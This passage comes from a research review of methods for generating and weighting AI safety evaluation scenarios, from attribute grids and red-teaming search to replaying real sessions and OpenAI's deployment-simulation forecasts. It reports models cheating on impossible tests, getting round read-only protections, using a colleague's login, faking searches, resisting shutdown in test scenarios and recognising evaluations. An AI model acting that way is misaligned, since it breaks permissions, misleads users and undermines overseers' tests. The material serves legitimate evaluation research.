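A low setting also makes the suite rate less precise, because versions of one scenario tend to turn out alike. If each scenario has five versions and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5 (an invented figure), the variance of the rate is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as with independent runs, so 50 runs give about as much precision as 17 independent ones. Low settings are better for checking whether small details change the outcome. When Gupta and colleagues compared versions in this way, the scenarios with middling average scores were the least stable,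 as they had been in exact repeats.

### Showing the generator what it has already written

A generator has no record of the scenarios it wrote in separate calls. A team can supply that record by asking for many scenarios in one call, asking for "another" in the same conversation, or listing the earlier scenarios in each new prompt.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* measures how much it helps to ask for several answers in one call. The study gave 18 open models real user requests that have many good answers, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Its metric, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. The best overall model scored 18.5% when each call asked for one answer, 19.7% when it asked for two, and 23.8% when it asked for all possible answers. For a model picked at random,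 the score rose from 9.9% to 18.1%.

The answers got worse and varied more in quality as the lists went on. Zhang and colleagues also found that quality drops when a call asks for too many responses. Both studies used fairly short outputs, whereas an agent scenario with emails and tool replies can run to several pages. A sensible compromise is to have the generator list one-line premises in a single call and then expand each one in a separate call. Expansion can reintroduce the stock plot, so the team still needs to compare the finished scenarios.

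Earlier scenarios in the prompt also act as examples. If the first ten all concern an AI that is about to be replaced, the eleventh may differ only enough to count as new. A short list of plots to avoid probably leads to less imitation than the full texts.

A list also tends to include each kind of thing once. Zhang and colleagues argue that a request for a list leads a model to spread its answers roughly evenly over related items. A generator asked for 50 things that happen to an office assistant might list "reformat a spreadsheet" and "discover that the finance director is stealing" once each, which gives them equal weight in the test suite.

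### Grids of attributes

A grid leaves fewer choices to the generator. The team lists attributes such as domain, type of user, stakes, tools and length, and gives each a few possible values. A program then picks a random value for each attribute, and the generator writes a scenario to match.

Random sampling should happen outside the model, in ordinary code. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that programming libraries can sample reliably from a given distribution, but language models can't do so as reliably. In its experiments, fine-tuning on synthetic examples brought 12 models closer to the requested distributions, including kinds they hadn't seen in training, but few evaluators will want to fine-tune a generator when they can sample with a line of code.

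The same work notes that outside random numbers are no help when nobody can list the valid outputs in advance. This is the main weakness of a grid, which fixes only the attributes that someone thought to name. Let a be the named attributes of a scenario and u everything else about it. The program draws a with weight w(a), and the generator fills in the rest with probability g(u | a). The suite then estimates

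Σ w(a) Σ g(u | a) f(a, u),

where the outer sum runs over the combinations in the grid and the inner one over the ways of completing each. The team can set w(a) to anything it likes, including the real shares if it knows them. It has no such control over g.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid omits how the agent learns of the conflict. In every cell, the generator has the agent learn of it from an email 90% of the time, while in deployment this happens in 5% of cases. If the target misbehaves in 30% of the email scenarios and 2% of the others, its misbehavior rate is 27.2% in the suite and 3.4% in deployment. Correcting the weights on domain, user and stakes doesn't change the suite's rate, because email scenarios are equally common in every cell.

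Grids also grow quickly. Five domains, four types of user, three levels of stakes, four sets of tools and three lengths make 720 combinations, so 100 scenarios can cover at most 14% of them. Some combinations make little sense, such as a homework tutor with access to a bank's payment system. Attributes are also correlated in real use, and sampling each one independently loses those correlations.

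The generator may not follow the grid, either, just as models playing personas seldom mentioned an assigned social class. A team can check for this by having another model read each finished scenario and fill in the attributes without seeing the ones the program drew. If scenarios meant to be "low stakes" are often labelled "high stakes", the mix of scenarios in the suite doesn't match the intended weights.

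### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, asks the model for several responses in one call, usually five, and a probability for each. The prompt tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution or only from its tails, for example from responses with a probability below 0.10. At five per call, a suite of 100 scenarios takes 20 calls. One variant has the model reason before it responds, and another asks for five more responses in each turn of the same conversation.

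The idea is that a mode-collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, so it produces the stock scenario when asked for just one. Asking for a distribution of scenarios instead yields a plausible distribution, which may be close to the one the model learned before preference training.

In poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, and human ratings of the output rose by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Direct prompting kept about 24%, based on the Tulu 3 poem scores. Lowering the probability threshold increased diversity, so a team can adjust how varied the output is. Larger models gained more from the method than smaller ones.

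It is less clear how much of this comes from the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report better results with verbalized sampling than with plain lists, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* reports in an appendix that it does about as well as plain listing, or worse. The two studies used different models and measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two prompts differ by one sentence, so an evaluator could try both on the request at hand.

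The stated probabilities seem like a possible source of the missing weights, and they are accurate in one narrow sense. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave a distribution over the US states, the average of ten trials closely matched how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 (a measure of mismatch that is 0 for identical distributions). *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that such checks cover only closed sets of answers (states, countries and programming languages) and compare the stated probabilities with how often each answer occurs in text.

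For test scenarios, even perfect probabilities would describe how often people write about a situation, not how often agents encounter it. For example, people write far more about machines that refuse to be switched off than about renaming files.

The team can lose much of the variety if it draws one of the five candidates per call according to their stated probabilities, instead of keeping all five. Suppose the model gives the stock scenario a probability of 0.6 and the four others 0.1 each (invented numbers). The stock scenario then makes up 60% of the suite if the team draws by probability, compared with 20% if it keeps all five.

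### Removing near-duplicates

Many pipelines generate more scenarios than they need and discard those that resemble one they have already kept. They usually compare embeddings and discard a new scenario if its similarity to a kept one exceeds a threshold. This can remove a large share of the output. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, a randomly chosen model's 50 answers included only about 28 distinct ones.

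The researchers used a trained classifier instead of a threshold to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. Its judgments matched human labels 79% of the time on one test set and 88% on another. The answers were mostly short, and judging whether two long scenarios share a plot is presumably harder. Comparing embeddings of full scenarios will also miss duplicates that set the same plot in different industries, so it is better to compare outlines.

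Removing scenarios can't add any that the generator doesn't write. In the earlier example, where training had reduced a scenario family from 1% to under 0.03%, the team would need about 3,800 calls on average to see that family once, and would discard nearly everything else it generated. Changing the prompt would take far fewer calls.

Removing near-duplicates also does harm when a set already resembles real use, because ordinary work is full of them. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 sessions, 950 are routine but fall into 20 groups of almost identical requests, while 49 ambiguous sessions and one sharp conflict are all different. Keeping one session from each group leaves 70 sessions. Routine work drops from 95% of the sample to 29%, and the share of sharp conflicts becomes about 14 times as large.

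Removing duplicate scenarios distorts how often each kind appears, but the team can easily correct for this by counting the copies of each scenario, including the one it keeps, and using that count as a weight. The weights restore deployment frequencies when the scenarios are sampled from real sessions, but for generated scenarios they only reflect how often the generator produced each one.

### Several generators

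Mixing models has limits because they share many defaults, but the choice of generator still matters. On requests from real users, five or more models were each clearly the best on at least 5% of the requests, and no model had a clear lead on 30% of them. Choosing the best model for each request gave a diversity coverage of 33.0%, compared with 23.8% for the best single model.

The 33.0% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the highest of 18 scores and reported that same score, which reflects luck as well as ability. A classifier that chose a model based only on the request reached 26.3%. Splitting the answers between the two best overall models raised the score only slightly in one comparison, to 25.6%, and not at all on held-out requests.

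A team writing one suite has an easier task than those researchers, who had a thousand requests. It can have several models write 20 scenarios each, read them, and choose a model. It should test them with the prompt it intends to keep, because the models that did best when asked to list every answer did worse than the single best model when asked for one answer at a time. The team should also consider quality as well as variety. The best single model in that study, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, gave 43 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was lower than that of a randomly chosen model. So small a model probably couldn't write a convincing office with working tools.

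In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with political questions, changing the model or adding web search altered both the type of question and its political slant. Adding two charged example questions, one from each side, made the generated questions more charged in both directions. The paper's main discussion describes no meaningful effect from reasoning effort, but its appendix reports that turning extended thinking off produced an almost perfect balance across the political spectrum. The spread of topics hardly changed in any of the tests, so a team that checked only topics would have missed the other changes.

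Examples also affect the form of a scenario. In the tests for self-preferential bias, all the examples asked the target to pick the best of several items, one of them labelled as its own. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote less direct scenarios, such as one that asked for a ranking of three research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. Even one example raised the measured bias. A team could run part of its suite without examples to get other kinds of scenario, but the elicitation rate would be lower.

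The model that plays the user matters as well, because varied scenarios are of little use if it makes them all come out the same. Gupta and colleagues had four models run the same scenarios to detect a quirk planted in the target model, a tendency to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. With GPT-5 running the conversations, the scores of the altered and normal versions of the target differed by about 1 point, compared with about 6 for the other models.

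### Evolutionary search that rewards novelty

Unlike the methods described so far, evolutionary search uses the target's responses. It starts with a set of scenarios, has a model alter or combine them, runs the target in the new scenarios, and keeps the ones that score well for the next round.

If the search scores scenarios only by how badly the target behaves, it soon narrows. In the earlier invented example of filtering drafts by a trial run, one round raised the share of tense scenarios from 50% to 97%, and a second would raise it to 99.9%. After that, the search mostly produces variations on whatever worked first.

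Quality-diversity search, developed in evolutionary computing and robotics, addresses this problem. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, published by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune in 2015. It divides possible solutions into cells by their characteristics and keeps the best one found in each cell. A new candidate can replace only the solution in its own cell, so a strong solution of one kind can't crowd out the others. *Rainbow Teaming*, from 2024, applied this to harmful chatbot prompts, with cells defined by type of risk and style of attack. A similar search over agent scenarios could define cells by domain and type of misconduct. Other versions replace fixed cells with a score bonus for behaviour that few earlier scenarios have brought out.

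This is a good way to find many different failures. The resulting collection is a poor basis for a rate, though. With C cells and one scenario in each, the average over the collection is

(1/C) Σ (the highest f(s) found in each cell).

Every cell counts equally, however rarely its situation occurs, and is represented only by its worst scenario. The average will keep rising as the search runs longer, even though the target hasn't changed. If the search scored each scenario on a single run, some of the scenarios it kept were selected by luck, so the team should run the final collection again before reporting how often each failure occurs.

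The cells have the same weakness as a grid. A search can fill every combination of domain and misconduct with the same plot, and a novelty bonus based on embeddings may reward moving that plot from a hospital to a bank. The search also exploits the judge's mistakes. If the judge scores a harmless action as sabotage in some unusual setting, the search will generate more scenarios like it.

### Searching over categories of realistic queries

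Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, describe a search meant to stay within what real users might type. Fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures, and methods that optimise a single prompt tend to find wording that no user would send. Rahn and Qi's team therefore searches for categories of query, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many queries in a category cause a failure, a new query from a user in that category will probably cause the same one.

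The researchers began with 1.4 million opening messages from public chat logs and preference datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message with ten attributes covering its tone, style, content and format. The researchers then trained one model to write categories, which are sets of one to four attributes, and another to write queries that fit a given category. The attributes in each training category came from a single real message, so they go together more naturally than attributes drawn at random from a grid. A reward model scored how badly the target's reply to each query broke a principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour, and a category's score was the average over 16 queries.

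One of the two search algorithms uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to produce high-scoring categories. It does not change the query writer, so the queries stay natural and varied within each category. The other algorithm keeps the five worst exchanges found so far, has Claude describe what their queries have in common, and tries new queries based on parts of that description, along with some from random categories. A single search of this kind settled quickly and depended heavily on where it started, which suggests that search can also collapse onto a few outputs. The researchers therefore ran 15 searches in parallel.

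Both algorithms did much better than drawing categories at random. With a budget of 102,400 queries to Llama-3.1-8B, the worst category found for the principle against AI supremacy averaged 11.7 with reinforcement learning, 10.9 with the other algorithm, and 2.9 with random draws. The scores have no fixed unit and are comparable only within one principle. Queries in Chinese that asked for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years often got the reply that AI would come to rule humanity. When asked for ten short ideas for grey-market car businesses, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested altering odometers and helping to stage accidents.

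Results like these depended on a filter. Without it, the search often drifted from realistic starting material to queries that looked like deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The researchers trained another model to recognise such queries and gave them the lowest possible score.

The method covers single chat messages, with no files, tools or long tasks. Extending it to agents would require a large collection of real agent sessions. The published scores also measure how badly the target behaves within a category, not how many real queries belong to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a category requires four independent attributes, each true of 5% of queries. About six queries in a million would fit, so a service with 100 million queries a day would get over 600 of them. That is enough to matter, but a rate measured by testing that category would apply to only about 0.0006% of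 the service's queries.

### Variety and frequency

A suite could include every kind of scenario equally often and still rank models wrongly for deployment. If each of the three kinds of scenario in the earlier invented comparison made up a third of the suite, model A would misbehave in 14.0% of runs and model B in 4.3%. A would still look about three times worse than B, although it is better in deployment. A search for failures would make this error worse by filling the suite with sharp conflicts.

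Batching, novelty rewards and removing duplicates all push a set towards equal weights for each kind of scenario. A team can put any weights on a grid's named attributes, but it has to get those weights from another source. These methods are still useful because a team can correct wrong weights later, but reweighting can't add missing kinds of scenario.

The random draws in the category study come closer than any other procedure here to supplying frequencies for each type of message. Rahn and colleagues describe this baseline as akin to "simulating a deployment", because the category writer learned from real messages how common each type is. Those messages come from a mixture of public datasets, so the frequencies don't describe any one product. The frequencies also come entirely from the data, and both search algorithms beat the baseline by moving away from them.

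## Seeding scenarios from real tasks and conversations

Records of real use contain deployment frequencies, which a generator can't work out by itself. A seed can be anything from a topic to a whole conversation that stops just before the target's next reply. It improves only the parts of the scenario it supplies, so a scenario with a genuine codebase can still have an unlikely plot.

### Documents as a starting point

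In the lightest form of seeding, the generator reads a document and writes a scenario based on it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how training text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety, and had it write test questions about the risks each one discusses. The resulting 4,174 questions each contain a short situation, an aligned action and a misaligned one. One question is based on a passage about an AI building its successor, from the story-like forecast *AI 2027*. In that question, the target designs its own successor and can make it loyal to the official specification or to the target's own values.

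Putting a different document in each prompt gives each call a different starting point, which should reduce repetition. Wright and colleagues, for example, got more varied claims when they added web passages to their prompts.

The generator still invents the whole situation, but the documents determine its subject. Texts on AI safety are mostly about AI going wrong, so questions based on them will be too. Tice and colleagues also designed the misaligned actions to be tempting, for example by making them a way to avoid a shutdown. Results varied even between two types of safety text. Their baseline model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the questions based on articles and 40% of those based on textbooks. A model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed did so on 31% and 22%, respectively.

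A team testing an office agent could seed scenarios with support tickets or job descriptions, which would bring the topics closer to ordinary work. But people file tickets when something has gone wrong, so tickets leave out sessions without problems.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Seeding can also supply the materials used in a scenario. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor a folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index describing each item. They also gave the auditor tools to search the folder and copy items into the scenario.

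They tested this on reward hacking, which here means getting a test to pass without fixing the problem. In each of five seeds, the user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test contains a condition that no correct code could meet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge. Across 50 audits, the realism win rate against the first author's Claude Code sessions was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% with the real material.

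For one seed, the researchers read the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified an audit. With real material, the judge cited a "too clean" transcript much less often, and implausible users or artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of. The auditor still has to invent what the tools return, as it does with DISH.

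The scenario also still follows the seed's plot, and real code does little to make an improbable plot more convincing. In another seed, the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Adding real material to this seed left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the seed raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge may be part of the problem, because real conversations containing harmful requests also did badly when the researchers compared them with other real conversations.

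Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many real user messages as inspiration for tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the simulated user messages it wrote were not much more realistic than before.

More realistic code didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, with wide error bars. Every one of these audits contains an impossible test. Estimating how often models cheat in deployment would require knowing how often users give an agent a test that can't pass, and putting real codebases in the folder doesn't provide that information.

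A company that already has customers can also seed the users' behaviour from real conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulators for a customer-service agent that handles card deliveries. Its developers configured the simulators with half of 8,000 real conversations and kept the other half for checking. The second half had 1,000 conversations from each of four versions of the agent, which they compared with 250 simulated ones per version. A judge model applied the same pass/fail checks to the real and simulated conversations, such as whether the agent's replies were concise.

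Holding back half of the conversations is a good precaution, because a simulator could match conversations it has seen by copying them. But *Screen Before You Serve* claims only to describe how the simulated and real samples differ. It does not claim that the simulated back-end systems behave like the real ones.

### Real sessions with a generated ending

A model can also write the rest of a scenario that begins with part of a real session. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested audits that reused only a user's opening message. These still lost most comparisons with the original sessions, so a single real message isn't enough.

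*LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) builds tests of scheming, sabotage of AI safety work and sycophancy by replaying a realistic agent session and adding a test request at the end. These tests were much harder to distinguish from deployment than widely used benchmarks or fully generated scenarios, and some came close to real conversations. The weak point is the added request, which can look very unusual after a believable history. For example, a long session about a payment form might end with a request to weaken a safety monitor.

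*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* spreads the generated part over several turns. A model reads a real coding session and picks a natural place to cut it. An auditor then plays the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges, steering towards the situation described in a seed. The study used 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection, to test Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro for overeagerness, which means going beyond what the user asked for.

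The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for audits that used the same seeds but built everything from scratch. The first two figures are based on only ten sessions. The judge also saw the real beginning of each continued session, which could have made a weak continuation look more realistic. Differences between sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the win rate, and differences between seeds accounted for almost none.

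The behaviour rates depended mostly on the seed. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred across the three targets, with the same 100 sessions used for each.

| Situation the auditor sets up | Behaviour counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files anyway | 6–31% |
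| A file the target needs to edit is read-only | Getting round the protection | 87–94% |

These suites are about equally realistic, yet their rates run from 1% to 94%, so realism is not enough to make a rate representative. Estimating a representative rate would also require knowing how often a coding agent meets a locked file, and under what rules. When the researchers added a written project rule against editing read-only files, two of the targets stopped editing them, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. A deployment rate for this behaviour would therefore depend on how many projects have such a rule.

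The choice of sessions affects the weights too. One repository would have supplied about 31 of the 100 sessions in a random draw, so the researchers took sessions from each repository in turn, up to four each. They also dropped sessions with known misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues drew their sessions from about 3,000 donated by four research fellows, and kept only those with more than five turns and an unmodified system prompt. These are sensible choices for an experiment, but the last two filters exclude quick jobs and customised agents, which are part of real use.

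Replaying a session also gives the target a history that another model wrote. All the SWE-Chat sessions in the overeagerness study came from Claude Code, and none of the targets was a Claude model. A target might notice that it didn't write the earlier turns and behave differently than it normally would. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models are much less likely than older ones to continue misaligned behavior that researchers have written into their history. Its transcripts show extreme misconduct, such as copying a model's weights out of a company, so replaying an ordinary coding session may change the target's behavior less.

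### Regenerating only the next reply

The next step is to remove the auditor altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026 as a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. It has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
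2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and count how often it occurs. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic. Check whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

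Let h be a prefix and f(h) the candidate's behaviour rate on it. If the simulated surroundings match the real ones, the forecast estimates

Σ q_old(h) f(h),

while the rate after release is

Σ q_new(h) f(h),

where q_old and q_new are the shares of each prefix in the old and new models' traffic. The generated distribution p has disappeared. No model has written the user's message or decided how common each kind of request should be, so the remaining problems are changes in traffic and faults in the simulated surroundings.

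The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and misaligned conduct, such as lying about tool results. GPT-5 graded only the final reply in each conversation, so the rates are per reply. GPT-5.4's real rate for fabricated facts was 322 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, about 3% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one fabrication if the cases were independent, and fewer would if they cluster.

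### How good the forecasts were

One baseline was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing set of tests made up of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The simulation also uses real messages, so the comparison is largely between a random sample of real use and a sample selected for failures. The other baseline was the naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

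The table separates rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases from those that changed less. The first two rows cover three releases and the nine disallowed-content categories that both methods measure. The last two rows cover only GPT-5.4.

| Measure | Large changes | Small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicts the right direction | 12 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Challenging Prompts predict the right direction | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 |
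| Simulation's rate is closer than the Challenging Prompts estimate | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Simulation's rate is closer than the naive forecast | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six Challenging Prompts errors were ties in the extremism category, where those prompts produced no failures before or after any of the releases. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The ties still count as failed forecasts, because the real extremism rate rose nearly eighteenfold in one of these releases and messages that had caused trouble in the past did not predict the increase.

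However, nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, and sorting them afterwards favours the simulation. By definition, the naive forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 for every large change and by less for every small one. The overall comparison is fairer, and the simulation did no better in it. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the naive forecast on a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

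The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a log scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker support than it may seem, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

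OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a fairly small typical error, with a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Such a forecast is far more useful for deciding whether to release a model than an elicitation rate from a suite of crisis scenarios, even if last month's figures would often do as well.

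The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a team relying on the forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved when the rate had tripled.

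Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers detected it when they later ran their audit on a simulation of that release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in this traffic, and it was fairly common, so this one detection doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer behaviour.

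The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new kind of misalignment, a claim the researchers limit to behaviours that occur in at least about 0.003% of replies. In roughly 700,000 samples, a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes the audit catches any behaviour that appears ten times or more.

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the pipeline and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The published analysis uses the later forecasts. After seeing the results, the researchers also corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made their own method look worse.

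### Separating traffic from surroundings

A wrong forecast can come from a change in what users ask or from a simulation that doesn't match the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old prefixes / simulated rate on new prefixes) × (simulated rate on new prefixes / real rate).

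The first factor shows the effect of the change in traffic, and the second shows the effect of the simulated surroundings. The two effects can partly cancel, so a forecast can look accurate because its errors went in opposite directions.

The surroundings caused most of the largest errors, including most of the calculator hacking error. With perfect surroundings, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one that serves real users, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because developers can fix their software more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

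But the result comes from two similar products released a few months apart. Traffic can also change a lot without a new model. Within a single deployment, the median category varied more from week to week than between successive models, although system prompt changes may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

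Real prefixes also largely prevent targets from recognising a test. A detector labelled 5.4% of real GPT-5.2 conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations, including a public coding benchmark and a mathematics exam. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and between 0.8% and 76% of traditional evaluation transcripts, depending on the group.

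In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. A forecast requires a new model to continue an older model's conversations, which might give the new model a clue whose effect this comparison doesn't test.

### Simulating the tools

Producing a chat reply requires only the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and some of those calls depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast, so another model has to generate the tool results. This makes the scenarios partly model-generated again, although the model generating the results is heavily constrained.

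Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the model simulating the tools four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for an identical call and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
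- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

In a test, a model saw the shared beginning of a session and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, which is almost exactly chance. Because both versions follow the same beginning, the model can't use the topic to identify the simulated one, as it can in the comparisons with Petri.

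This is the best realism result for agents so far, but it required material that few evaluators have. The researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, and the users were employees of an AI company. The original session is also least helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one, as it might when it does something new. Even if a judge can't tell the two kinds of transcript apart, rare behaviour may occur more often in one than in the other.

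Comparing behaviour rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its misalignment rates were close to those in the real sessions ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). For GPT-5.5, the candidate model in this study, the published results include forecasts but no post-release rates to compare them with.

### Public conversations as a substitute

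Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use public ones. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers gathered them by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting rates with those in real traffic.

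Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. WildChat also identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are better than one might expect from WildChat conversations, which are two or three years old and mostly short.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If WildChat gives 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the real figure could plausibly be from 1 to 110. Forecasts this accurate can separate common problems from rare ones, but they can't show whether a rate has doubled.

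WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they are much older than the model. Old requests can therefore reveal a new fault if the fault doesn't depend on a new kind of request.

The results were much worse for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. The exact figure is hard to interpret, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agent-related ones. The two numbers must therefore measure error differently. A separate statistical score also showed significantly larger errors for the agent-related categories, so the finding that these categories did worse seems reliable, even if the size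 of the gap is unclear.

The likely reason is that WildChat contains little agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex, so WildChat is unlikely to help much in estimating how often a coding agent will misbehave.

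Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which graders use to tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 times. It had fairly little effect on most categories, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

### What past conversations leave out

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can replay. OpenAI sampled only from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, and all Codex and API traffic. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files. The main forecasts therefore provide little evidence about agents that work through a company's documents, which is the situation many safety scenarios describe.

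Users also don't ask for things the current model can't do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of requests after a release are of a kind the old model couldn't handle, and that the new model misbehaves in 2% of these and 0.1% of the rest. A simulation on old conversations forecasts 0.1%, but the real rate is 0.195%, nearly twice as high. More old conversations wouldn't help, because none contains the new kind of request. Williams and colleagues say their good results between similar models shouldn't count as evidence for releases that change what a model can do. To test new abilities, a team still has to write scenarios or watch a small trial release.

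Regenerating a single reply also leaves out everything that would have followed. A user might object, or give the agent more freedom after an hour of good work. In the researchers' early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts, but their main study was of chat, where most kinds of misbehaviour can occur within one reply.

OpenAI says that at this sample size the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards could lower this limit, but only for risks that the old conversations can bring out. So evaluators still need stress tests for the rarest failures.

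The best version of this method depends on the developer. OpenAI supplied the conversations, wrote the graders and measured the results, and outsiders can check the registered forecasts but not the private conversations behind the scores. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers test newer public datasets, collected with users' consent, against their private records and publish how well the two agree. Outside evaluators could then use those datasets with a known margin of error, which they would need to update as people used the models differently.

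## What a rate measured on generated scenarios says about deployment

Few evaluators can replay a developer's private conversations, so many published behaviour rates still come from generated suites. A reader who learns that a model misbehaved in 32% of a suite might draw any of four conclusions, each harder to support than the one before:

1. The model can behave this way.
2. On this suite, it behaves this way more often than some other model.
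3. It will also behave this way more often than the other model in deployment.
4. In deployment, it will behave this way at a particular rate.

### What each claim requires

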